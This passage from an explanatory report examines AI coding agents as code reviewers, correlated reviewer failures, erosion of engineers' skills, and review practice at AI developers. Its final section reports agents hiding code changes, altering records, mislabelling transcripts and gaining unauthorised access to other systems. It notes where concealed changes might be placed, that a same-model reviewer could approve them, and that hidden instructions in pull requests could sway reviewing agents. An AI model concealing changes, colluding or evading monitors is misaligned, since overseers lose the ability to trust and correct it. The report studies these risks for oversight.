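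A third test, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), gave much lower detection rates. It traced 584 known defects in open-source projects back to the pull requests that had introduced them. The strongest review agents detected only about a third, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. All these defects had already passed the projects' own checks, so they were probably harder to find than average. That can't explain the whole difference, since Opus 5 found almost two-thirds of the bugs that surfaced after a merge. Differences in the models, the tools and the rules for counting a match probably contributed too. A company can't assume that a published detection rate will hold for its own code, but it can measure its own rate with seeded defects.

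One favourable case comes from Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published in April 2026 after users complained that its coding agent had become worse. One cause was a change meant to clear the agent's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Because of a bug, the program cleared it on every later turn too, so the agent no longer had access to its reasons for what it was doing. Several human and automated reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff had all failed to catch the bug.

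Anthropic later ran its review agent on the faulty pull requests. The agent found the bug when it used Opus 4.7 and had access to the other repositories it needed, but not when it used Opus 4.6. This is a single bug, which Anthropic chose after it knew the answer, and Anthropic sells the tool. Anthropic also doesn't report how many false alarms the agent would raise on sound changes. Still, the agent found a bug that several people had missed, and access to related code seems to have mattered, because Anthropic responded by letting its reviewer read more repositories.

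### What a second reviewer adds

To deal with missed defects, Monperrus proposes using several independent agents and requiring them to agree before a change is merged. The benefit depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If one reviewer misses a share *p* of all defects, another misses a share *q*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q)).

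The term *pq* is the share that both would miss if their mistakes were unrelated, and the rest is the effect of the overlap. Suppose there are 1,000 defects and each reviewer misses 20% of them, so that one reviewer alone leaves 200:

| Correlation *r* | Defects missed by both | Defects that only the second reviewer catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 |
| 1 | 200 | 0 |

Two reviewers with nothing in common can still tend to miss the same defects, because some defects are harder to see. If each reviewer misses 5% of the easier half of 1,000 defects and 35% of the harder half, each misses 200 in total. Even if their mistakes on any particular defect are unrelated, both will miss about 63 of the same defects, compared with 40 if all the defects were equally hard to see.

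In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program, running all the versions together and accepting the majority's answer. This works well only if the versions rarely fail on the same input. For the experiment, published as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 27 students at two universities separately wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

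Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and Knight and Leveson's test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot one of the two cases in which three points lie on a straight line. The researchers blamed a poor grasp of geometry, because the specification was clear on this point.

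Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs that agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the agent or the language did not remove the overlap. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake of using the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them.

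Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs, from 387 for a single program to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which caused more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single program would have been about 173. When two of the three programs make the same mistake, the majority vote produces the wrong answer.

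*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models on 224 programming problems. A majority vote among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 24% when all five came from the same model. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, so telling a second session of the same model to be a strict reviewer may do little to make it independent. Failures overlapped most on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a second check would be most useful. Many of the models were small or are now old.

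### Agents reviewing other agents' work

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested whether reviewers miss the same errors, using 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by a new session of Opus 4.6 and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Opus 4.6.

The two members of the mixed pair missed 65 of the same errors. If their misses were unrelated, they would have about 54 in common. In the formula above, this difference corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. If two reviewers with the same correlation each missed 20% of 1,000 defects, about 90 defects would get past both.

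The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because it was a different model. On the pieces where a comparison was possible, two reviews by GPT-5.4 matched 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair matched 56.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A weaker model from another company, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had no advantage over Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work. Moving the review to a new session also made little difference, so a company that replaces a DBA's separate reading with a handover between sessions probably restores only a small part of what that reading provided.

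All the material was in Korean, and only a third of it was code. The rest was tutorials and presentation scripts. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by line number and keyword, so it may have miscounted some. On the code alone, Opus 4.6 scored higher than the other models. Results also varied between runs. Three rounds of review by Opus 4.6 matched 56, 37 and 29 errors, although Monperrus describes agent reviews as deterministic. An agent that approves a change in one session might object to the same change in another.

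*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let the reviewer replace the code it reviewed. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming contest problems, then reviewed their own and each other's solutions without running them. The table shows the share of solutions that passed hidden tests and how many the reviewer repaired or broke.

| Author | Without review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
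|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 repaired, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 repaired, 6 broken) |
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 repaired, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 repaired, 13 broken) |

GPT-5.5 sometimes broke a solution by replacing a working method with a new one that failed. The stronger author also did better alone than any combination that included the weaker one. A company that adds a reviewer from another vendor for diversity can therefore make its code worse if that reviewer is weaker and can edit the code.

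Contest solutions are much shorter than most business software, and a reviewer that could run tests would probably have broken fewer of them. The reviewer in the study also had to return a complete program even if it found nothing wrong, which may have encouraged rewriting. A reviewer that only comments can't break code directly, but its comments may still lead to broken code if the author is an agent that accepts all of them.

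### Rejecting correct code

A reviewer that objects to everything would miss no defects, so a detection rate means little without the rate of false alarms. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five models on more than 700 short tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. Without running the code, the models had to judge whether it met the written requirement.

On one set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 26% of the correct solutions. When it also had to explain its verdict and propose a fix, it rejected 36%. For GPT-4o, the share of correct solutions rejected rose from 26% to 73%, while the share of faulty solutions accepted fell from about 2% to zero. Asking for more explanation made the models stricter but not more accurate overall. Almost half of the mistaken rejections were for supposed logic errors, and 14% were based on a requirement that the model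 had made up.

Running the code corrected many of these mistakes. Jin and Chen tested both the original program and the model's proposed fix, and overturned the rejection if, for example, both passed and behaved the same. This reduced the average rate of mistaken rejections on the same tasks from about 55% to 16%. The method also let through slightly more faulty code in most cases, because the tests did not cover every fault.

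The models in that experiment are old, and newer ones seem more accurate. In the test on security flaws, Grok 4.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 never reported the flaw after developers had fixed it. But they made only 4% to 13% fewer findings of all kinds on the repaired code than on the original. Some of the findings on repaired code may have been correct, but a team that blocks a merge whenever an agent finds something would still block many repaired changes.

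The harm from false alarms depends on how rare defects are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are defective, and an agent catches 40 of them but also rejects 10% of the 950 sound changes. Developers then see 135 rejections, 95 of them mistaken, and may get used to overriding them. If two such agents must both approve and their mistakes are unrelated, they miss only two defects instead of ten, but reject about 180 sound changes. Diversity among agents catches more defects but also causes more false alarms, so under Monperrus's rule that agents must agree, each additional agent increases the number of sound changes rejected.

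### Requirements that the code does not contain

A reviewing agent trained by another company has different gaps in its knowledge because its training data differs, but it reads the same code. Suppose a shop's policy is to write to customers who haven't stated a language in the main language of the country they live in. The first agent doesn't know this and sends these customers emails in English. Its code is tidy, and its tests confirm that the emails are in English. A second agent could find the code and tests consistent, whichever company trained it.

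Zietsman (2026) tested this kind of error in three small experiments, each with five short functions that contained one planted bug. Claude found all the bugs when they were textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years. It did worse when the code was wrong only by a profession's convention. One function estimated interest rates between two known points with a method bond markets don't use. Claude missed this in all five attempts, and each time raised a different concern about how the data was sorted.

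In the third experiment, four review tools from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon each examined another five functions five times. One function broke the American medical coding rule that a code for the external cause of an injury can't be the main diagnosis. All 20 reviews missed it. Another function swapped the fuel reserves required for jet and piston aircraft. Google's Gemini caught this every time and the other three tools never did, so a different model helped where it happened to have the relevant knowledge. Anthropic's Claude stated that the swapped values were the official ones. Monperrus would call in a person when an agent reports uncertainty, but Claude was confident in its wrong answer. A rule requiring human review of every change to certain tables or files doesn't depend on the agent's confidence.

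These experiments are too small to show how common such errors are. Zietsman chose the bugs to test the argument, and the four reviewers were not fully independent because Amazon's tool ran on an Anthropic model. But the conventions were at least public, whereas the shop's language policy is not in any model's training data.

*PROBE* (2026) suggests a similar gap on a larger scale. Ten leading models searched open-source projects for bugs, and they agreed with each other about what to fix but not with the people who maintain those projects. Maintainers may learn which faults matter from users' complaints, which aren't in the code. The agents' other findings could also be real bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

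### What an executable specification adds

An executable specification is a statement of required behaviour that a computer can run as a test. For the shop, one might read:

- Given a customer in Poland who has stated no language,
- when she places an order,
- then the confirmation email is in Polish.

A developer or an agent connects each line to code that creates the customer, places the order and checks the email. The English version would fail this test before any reviewer saw it.

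The test adds information about what the shop wants, which a second agent can't work out from the code. Prose can also supply this information. In the first run of Zietsman's second experiment, comments in the code happened to state the conventions, and Claude checked the code against them. But Jin and Chen found that models can misjudge code even when they have the requirement in prose. A test gives the same result whichever model wrote the code, apart from occasional faults in the test itself, and it can block the merge automatically. It is also immune to instructions hidden in a pull request that tell the reviewing agent to approve it, an attack that Monperrus acknowledges as unsolved. Several agents might follow the same hidden instructions, which would be a common-cause failure.

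Specifications caught every bug in Zietsman's experiments, but that was guaranteed because Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were. A real team has to decide what to specify without knowing that. If the coding agent misunderstands a requirement and writes both the code and the specification, both will contain the same mistake and the test will pass. Someone who knows the requirements therefore has to write or confirm the specification, and the coding agent must not be able to change it afterwards.

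Agents can reduce the work of writing such specifications. Zietsman cites a study at BMW in which a model drafted them from written requests in under five minutes, and practitioners often reported saving a full day per feature. The practitioners still had to check that the drafts described what they wanted.

Zietsman also lists the kinds of defect that specifications miss. The examples from the shop are added here.

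| Why a specification misses the defect | Example at the shop | What might catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody wrote one for this case | A customer changes her language while an order is being processed | A reviewer who looks for missing cases, then a new specification |
| There are too many combinations | One mixture of language, currency and discount produces a broken email | Tests that generate many random inputs, or a reviewer with different blind spots |
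| It appears only in the running system | Two servers update the same preference at once | Load tests and monitoring |
| It concerns the structure of the code | The new column duplicates the language stored in billing | Automatic rules about structure, or a reviewer who can read both systems |
| The requirement itself is wrong | Many customers in Poland would rather get English emails | Customers, and the staff who talk to them |

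Zietsman would use agent review mainly for structural problems that automatic rules can't catch because nobody has written down the intended design. The duplicate language column is a good example, if the agent has access to the billing system. Even then, the agent would miss the accounting department's nightly export, which the DBA remembered from repairing it.

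## How specialists' skill and knowledge of the system decline

The DBA learned about the accounting department's nightly export by spending a weekend repairing it. If an agent does such repairs, the next DBA won't learn about the export that way. Handing over routine work can therefore weaken the skill and knowledge of the people a company still relies on when the agent fails.

### What automation leaves to people

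*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in chemical plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate tasks because they consider the human operator unreliable, yet they leave the operator the tasks they don't know how to automate. The operator is also expected to take over when something goes wrong. This takes more skill than routine work, but the operator no longer does the routine work that maintained that skill.

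An experienced operator can correct a process with a few smooth adjustments, but after months of only watching may overshoot like a beginner. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use, and operators learn how to control a process only by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants manually sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but someone who has to take over suddenly must act on very little information.

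Bainbridge also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A software company in its first year with agents similarly relies on skills its specialists gained by doing the work themselves, so good results that year are little evidence of how it will perform in the fifth.

### A night on call

Suppose the online shop has 60 incidents a year and six engineers take turns being on call, so each handles about ten. An agent then learns to resolve 54 of the 60. Each engineer now handles about one a year, always one the agent couldn't resolve.

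One night the order emails stop. The agent restarts the email service, adds servers and changes a timeout, but the emails are still down after 40 minutes, so it wakes the engineer. She has to find out what the agent changed and which symptoms come from those changes rather than the original fault. A year earlier, when she still handled the smaller alarms herself, she would have known how long the email queue usually gets at that hour. The agent may also have hidden the warning signs. Bainbridge noted that automatic control can compensate for a growing fault until it is too large to control. If the agent had been restarting a failing server every night for weeks, nobody would have seen the trend.

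Practitioners describe similar losses, though their accounts are testimony and don't measure how common the problem is. Great Circle (2026) writes that engineers who haven't recently worked on a service miss discrepancies they would once have noticed, and that those who rarely troubleshoot by hand get worse at it. In Maestro's *AI Fails Like We Do* (2026), Sylvain Kalache of Rootly, which sells incident management software, points out that the change history still names the author of broken code, but that this person may have prompted an AI assistant to write it and not know the code. J. Paul Reed, a former release and operations engineer, says that relying too heavily on AI can double recovery times, according to the summary of his talk *The Ironies of A^2 I^2*.

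### Experiments with developers

Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 52 mostly junior software engineers. All had used Python every week for more than a year, but none knew Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. They built two features with Trio and then took a quiz. Half could use a chat assistant that would write the complete code if asked.

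The engineers who used the AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, and those who worked without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill an on-call engineer needs most. The engineers without AI made more errors while working, and Anthropic suspects that they learned from resolving those errors. Engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

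Scores seemed to depend on how the engineers used the assistant. Twelve relied on it to write or debug their code, and their groups averaged below 40%. Another twelve asked it for explanations or asked only about concepts, and their groups averaged at least 65%. But the engineers chose these approaches themselves, so the second twelve may have scored higher because they were better at learning.

The engineers took the quiz right after the task, so it didn't measure what they would remember months later. It also measured how well they learned something new, whereas a DBA who hands work to an agent risks losing something already learned. Anthropic expects coding agents to have a stronger effect than the chat assistant did.

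*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment that came closer to the task of repairing code. Its 35 participants, who included students and professional developers, each wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chat model. The researchers then planted errors in both. On average, participants found 11% more errors in the code they had written alone and finished 20% faster. The paper also cites a study of 54 students who built a website, in which those who used a coding agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot.

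In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One said that debugging a hard problem by hand means reading code and documents that don't help solve it but do show how the system works. Much of that reading disappears when Claude goes straight to the fault. A senior engineer said that junior colleagues came with questions less often, although they got better answers and learned faster. People need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by using it, which Anthropic calls a "paradox of supervision".

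Other employees were less worried, including one who admitted to losing skills but thought the skills would return if needed. The respondents all worked for a company that sells coding agents, and their responses were not anonymous. People with strong opinions may also have been more likely to reply. The survey recorded what these engineers noticed and feared but did not test their skills.

### Pilots and doctors

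Airlines have automated expert work for much longer than software teams have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. The pilots could still steer by hand and read their instruments fairly well, even if they rarely practised. But when they had to navigate without the flight computer, only one of the 16 avoided every significant error.

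The researchers also made instruments fail and switched off the warnings. The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but many didn't compare the faulty instrument with a working one, and 12 of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. Diagnosing a software outage is much more like diagnosing a faulty instrument than like steering a plane. The researchers hadn't tested the same pilots earlier, so the experiment can't show how much skill they had lost. Manual flying skills may fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots and found that the accuracy of manual landing approaches differed between groups with different amounts of practice.

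Two studies of colonoscopy had different results. In Poland, after doctors began using AI routinely, they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this drop as only a signal, because comparing two periods can't rule out other causes. In Norway, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations and found no significant loss. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of examinations before using AI, 31.5% while using it and 30.0% after they stopped.

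Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Lost skill might therefore return once people stop using AI. That would not help the on-call engineer much. Her situation resembles that of the Polish doctors, because the agent is still in use and she works alone only when it fails. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have depended on it too little to lose any skill.

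### Comprehension debt

Even a highly skilled engineer will struggle to repair a system she doesn't understand. Gaps in a team's understanding of its system, known as comprehension debt, can grow unnoticed because the tests pass and customers get their features, as practitioners describe in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026). The students in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (2026) discovered their gaps later, when they had to change code they had accepted without understanding it.

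Suppose an agent at the shop installed the trigger that copies each customer's language from the old column to the new one, and nobody studied how it works. A year later, another agent proposes deleting the old column. The reviewer has never heard of the trigger, so they don't know to ask whether the team removed it first, and they approve what looks like a harmless one-line change. The trigger then fails whenever someone updates a customer's record, and the on-call engineer gets reports that customers can't change their addresses, with no sign that the problem involves languages.

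She could give the error to an agent, which might well fix it within minutes. A participant in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described working this way, then running regression tests to check that nothing else had broken. According to the study, this bypasses the debt without reducing it. The shop works again, but nobody understands the trigger any better, so the next review will be no stronger, as in the cycle that Agarwal and colleagues described.

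Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners for *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*. One could no longer change parts of his system because he couldn't trace why they were built as they were. Another thought engineers didn't need to understand the code of a short-lived prototype but wanted them to understand every statement of a database migration. How much code a team can leave poorly understood therefore depends on the damage that code can do.

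### The case that little is lost

Even before agents, teams had gaps in their understanding, and no single developer understood all of a large system. Agents can help fill these gaps. In Anthropic's survey, 42% of respondents used Claude every day to understand existing code. An engineer who inherits a service from someone who has left can now get an explanation from an agent in minutes. Specialists who no longer handle routine alarms may also have more time to design systems that fail less often, if the company leaves them that time instead of cutting their jobs.

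*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett et al., 2025), the largest experiment on later maintenance, found no sign that AI assistance made code harder for other developers to maintain. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a web application, with or without AI assistance. In the second, new participants extended a randomly assigned solution from the first phase without AI. They took about as long and produced code of similar quality whether or not AI had helped write the original.

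This is good evidence that AI assistance doesn't make code harder for others to maintain, at least for the assistants of late 2024. The study didn't test whether developers understood their own code. Everyone in the second phase was new to the code, so the study couldn't measure any advantage developers gain from writing it by hand. Borg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

### Explanations during an emergency

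An explanation on request can replace knowledge held beforehand only when there is time to read it. If order emails are late, an engineer can spend ten minutes reading how the queue works. At Knight Capital, about $1.5 billion more in unwanted positions would have built up in those ten minutes.

An explanation helps most when somebody has recorded the relevant fact and the engineer knows what to ask. During GitLab's 2017 accident, engineers didn't know that the copying program normally waits without displaying a message. An agent could probably have told them, because the program is public, but it couldn't have told the shop's engineer about the accounting export, which nobody had documented.

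She also has to judge whether the explanation is right. The agent has just failed to solve the problem, and its explanation may contain the same mistake that made it fail. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* (2026) cites research discussed by Reed in which people performed substantially better with correct AI diagnoses than they did alone, and substantially worse with incorrect ones. An outage may also make the agent unavailable, especially if the shop and the agent run on the same cloud service. The agent's explanations can replace much of an engineer's memory of the code, but she still needs enough skill to recognise a wrong explanation and to start work without one.

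### Keeping people in practice

A company can first reduce the number of emergencies that depend on human skill. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown when stopping is simple and cheap, and a reliable automatic response when a failure develops within seconds. People need to practice handling the remaining emergencies.

In a recovery drill, or game day, engineers deal with a failure that somebody has caused deliberately. Drills can reveal missing backups and outdated instructions as well as train people, but there is only weak evidence that they prepare people for unfamiliar failures. In the experiment by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said they practised instrument failures handled them no better than the others, possibly because their training covered only a few familiar cases. In an interview in Thoughtful Technologist's *The Root Cause of Never Learning*, Adrian Hornsby, formerly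 an engineer on Amazon's fault injection team, argues that the same incidents recur after a decade of such exercises. Both points favour varied drills in which the participants don't know what caused the failure. Bainbridge thought that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault.

Engineers can also take turns doing routine work by hand. If the shop gave people a third of the incidents its agent could resolve, each engineer would handle about four a year instead of one. Recovery from those incidents would take longer, so the shop should choose ones that do little harm. The airline association IATA similarly now advises pilots to fly manually at regular intervals, and investigators named a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude as a contributing cause of the 2009 Air France 447 crash, according to *Collaborative Work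 with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. IATA's advice is based on accidents and studies of skill loss, but it doesn't establish how much practice is enough.

A third measure requires a person to explain a change before approving it. Oertel and colleagues cite experiments in which people who relied on an external aid later remembered less, but the loss almost vanished when they knew a memory test was coming. A reviewer who expects questions might likewise pay more attention. But the engineers in the Trio experiment also knew about their quiz, and the group with AI still scored lower. The researchers had encouraged the engineers to work quickly, so requiring an explanation will probably do little unless reviewers get time to prepare it. Reviewers should also explain the change without looking at the agent's summary, and a colleague should ask what would happen if part of the change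 failed.

### Detecting the decline

Average recovery time can improve even as engineers get worse at resolving incidents. Suppose 54 of the shop's 60 incidents used to take 20 minutes each and the other six took two hours each, for an average of 30 minutes. The agent now resolves the 54 in two minutes each, but the engineers, out of practice, need three hours for each of the other six. The average has fallen to about 20 minutes, even though the hardest incidents take 50% longer. The shop should therefore track the hard incidents separately.

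Records of how much people use AI don't show whether their skill and knowledge are declining. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) explains that someone can delegate heavily and still understand the result, while a single opaque but critical component can leave a large gap in understanding. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, notes that two people can produce the same work with AI but gain different amounts of skill. A team has to test people without the agent to see the difference.

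Twice a year, the shop could plant faults in a test copy of its system and time how long its engineers take to find and repair them unaided. Half the faults should be in services that people still maintain and half in services that agents maintain. The explanations in the table are inferences, and with six engineers, a single bad result may be due to chance.

| Result compared with the last round | Likely explanation | Response |
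|---|---|---|
| Slower in all services | Diagnostic skill is fading | Give people more routine incidents |
| Slower only in services that agents maintain | Comprehension debt is growing | Have engineers study, explain and repair those services |
| Quick diagnosis but slow recovery | People rarely use the recovery tools, or the instructions are out of date | Practise restoring backups and reversing releases |
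| Good results in planned drills, poor ones without warning | Engineers lack a current picture of the system | Have the agent report its actions, and call a person earlier |
| Only one engineer finds the faults | The team's knowledge depends on one person | Pair that engineer with others |

The first round has to take place before the agent takes over, or the team will have nothing to compare later results with.

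## AI companies whose own models write and review their code

At a company that builds AI models, coding agents also work on the code that trains the next model, the tests that measure its behaviour and the tools that monitor it. A mistake there can alter the next model or make it look safer than it is, whereas a mistake in an online shop's email code sends some customers the wrong email. The mistake may go unnoticed, and if someone does find it, repairing the damage may mean training the model again.

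*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which agents write about 70% of a program that trains many variants of a model, scores them and passes the best one to other teams. People review every pull request and the tests pass. The team lead believes the program excludes training runs that stop early, but it fills in their missing scores with the median of the completed runs. It could therefore pick a variant partly for a safety score that was never measured.

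A reviewer at such a company must also consider that an agent may be pursuing something other than its task. Case studies on Anthropic's alignment blog describe agents that hid a code change, altered records and mislabelled a transcript. They show that models can act this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary work.

This second danger makes a reviewer's record harder to interpret. An agent trying to hide a change, unlike one that merely overlooks a case, has reason to put it where reviewers seldom look, such as in a test file or a long, dull pull request. A reviewer who catches 80% of seeded mistakes may therefore catch far fewer concealed changes, so the company should also plant some that a person or an agent has tried to hide. A second session of the same model is an especially doubtful reviewer because of the risk of a common-cause failure, in which whatever led the first session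 to hide the change also leads the second to approve it.

### What the companies report

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes most of their code. Bodkin and colleagues cite more than 80% of merged code at Anthropic as of May 2026, and 80% at OpenAI, according to an interview with its president, Greg Brockman. Google's figure is 75%, and it is the only one of the three that comes with a statement that engineers approve the code.

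Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, published a scale of AI adoption in July 2026 and placed Anthropic on step 3, moving towards step 4. At step 3, automatic reviews check the work and people step in only for exceptions. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents itself. This suggests that Anthropic no longer expects a person to read every change, although it is one employee's description and not a written approval rule.

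Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work as of August 2026, meaning that Claude does most of the work from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects and approves it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the person can do all of this without understanding the result. At OpenAI, the researcher Daniel Selsam has written that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts under the name roon thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago. These are personal impressions, and OpenAI may have stricter rules for its most sensitive code.

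The companies also use automated review as part of their evidence about safety. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argued that its summer 2025 models posed no significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Its appendices cover an automated auditor and an evaluation by an outside organisation, Apollo Research.

Some of this review is now too large for people to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, or records of what its models did. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work.

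The search found the four cases Anthropic already knew about, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. It found no others as serious. This is some evidence that the search works, but a search that detects only half of such cases would still find all four one time in 16. The four cases were also similar, since all of them happened in tests built by the same partner.

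People still handle what the automation flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That person can correct a false alarm but won't hear about an attempt the classifier misses.

Bodkin and colleagues found no leading AI developer that publishes a measure of whether its staff understand the agents' work. Anthropic and OpenAI report how often people intervene, but someone can intervene because a result looks wrong without knowing why it is wrong. Neither company has said what intervention rate would lead it to limit its use of agents.

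### Review in public AI projects

Without such figures from the companies, Bodkin and colleagues measured review in public projects on GitHub. Their sample covers 224 organisations: 179 AI developers with 1,278 repositories, and 45 larger organisations with 857 repositories about AI. They compared the period from October 2025 to June 2026 with the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in common use. Each quarter had 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests.

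The researchers identified AI use from branch names, agents' own user accounts, and marks that agents leave in the change history. By the second quarter of 2026, about 17% of pull requests had at least one of these signs. They counted a pull request as reviewed if a person other than its author formally reviewed it within eight weeks.

The review rate for pull requests without detected AI use stayed at roughly 80% throughout the study. The rate for those with detected AI use was usually lower, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The table shows the last month.

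| Merged pull requests, June 2026 | Review rate, counting every pull request equally | Review rate, weighting projects by their regular contributors | Human comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 78.8% | 78.2% | 1.82 |
| Detected AI use | 71.2% | 78.1% | 1.44 |
| From accounts that merge very many | 19.8% | 43.9% | 0.80 |

Weighting each project by its number of regular contributors removes the gap between the first two rows. Suppose one project has 50 contributors and reviews 80 of its 100 AI pull requests, while another has two contributors and reviews 60 of its 100. Counting every pull request equally gives a review rate of 70%. Weighting by contributors gives about 79%, because the small project has little weight. The gap therefore seems to come from projects that merge many AI pull requests relative to their number of contributors. The weighted rate better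 describes review practice in a typical contributor's project, but the unweighted rate is better for estimating how much unreviewed code gets merged.

The last row of the table covers 42 accounts that Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, which merged at least 300 pull requests in one of the quarters studied. Some may belong to people running many agents, but the researchers defined the group by volume alone and drew no conclusion about its AI use. Such accounts also existed in early 2024, when about half of their pull requests got a human review. That share later fell, but it fell less among projects active throughout the study, to a median of about 40%.

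The monthly figures imply that, as these accounts merged more pull requests, their share of all unreviewed pull requests rose from about 9% in March 2024 to 39% in June 2026. Over the same period, the review rate for all three groups together fell from about 77% to 68%, although the rate for pull requests without detected AI use hardly changed.

In early 2024, reviewers wrote about four comments per 1,000 lines of code, and the rate later fell. Bodkin and colleagues consider the decline a sign of reduced attention, but much of it comes from longer pull requests. Among those without detected AI use, the average reviewed pull request grew from about 370 changed lines in March 2024 to 600 in June 2026, while comments on each fell from about 1.4 to 1.1. Pull requests with detected AI use were longer still and also received about 1.1 comments each. The line counts include automatically generated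 files, which need little comment, so the fall in comments per line may exaggerate the decline in attention.

### Whether public projects resemble private ones

At the AI companies, models write at least three-quarters of the code, whereas only 17% of the public pull requests had a sign of AI use. That 17% is a minimum, because some tools leave no mark and some merge methods erase it, so the group without detected AI use includes an unknown amount of AI-written code. If reviewers also check that code less often, the true gap in review rates is larger than 8.1 points.

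The choice of projects also matters because Bodkin and colleagues excluded organisations whose AI use was hardly visible, and they acknowledge that contributors to public projects may have reasons to hide it. A company may also review code privately before publishing it, and the public record would then omit that review.

The mid-sized company that ordered its developers to double their output is a useful comparison because its records are private. Human review declined more steeply there than in the public projects. But the company sells business software, so its records, like those of the public projects, don't show what happens at an AI developer.

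The public figures therefore can't be used to estimate the rate at Anthropic or OpenAI, and Cherny's description suggests that people at Anthropic read a smaller share of changes. The companies could settle the question by publishing the share of merged changes that a second person reviewed, with separate figures for training code, safety tests and monitoring tools, because an overall average could hide a low rate in these areas.

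### An audit of what people understand

A review rate shows that somebody approved a change but not that they understood it. Bodkin and colleagues therefore propose comprehension audits, in which people explain their work to independent experts:

1. The auditors select a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. It may consist of hundreds of pull requests.
2. They study the code, results and records without telling the team.
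3. They call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice, lasting perhaps 90 minutes. The team may use AI tools to find and display its work but not to produce answers.
4. They ask what the work does, why the team designed it that way and how it can fail. At least one person must be able to answer on each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because experts in the field often can't.
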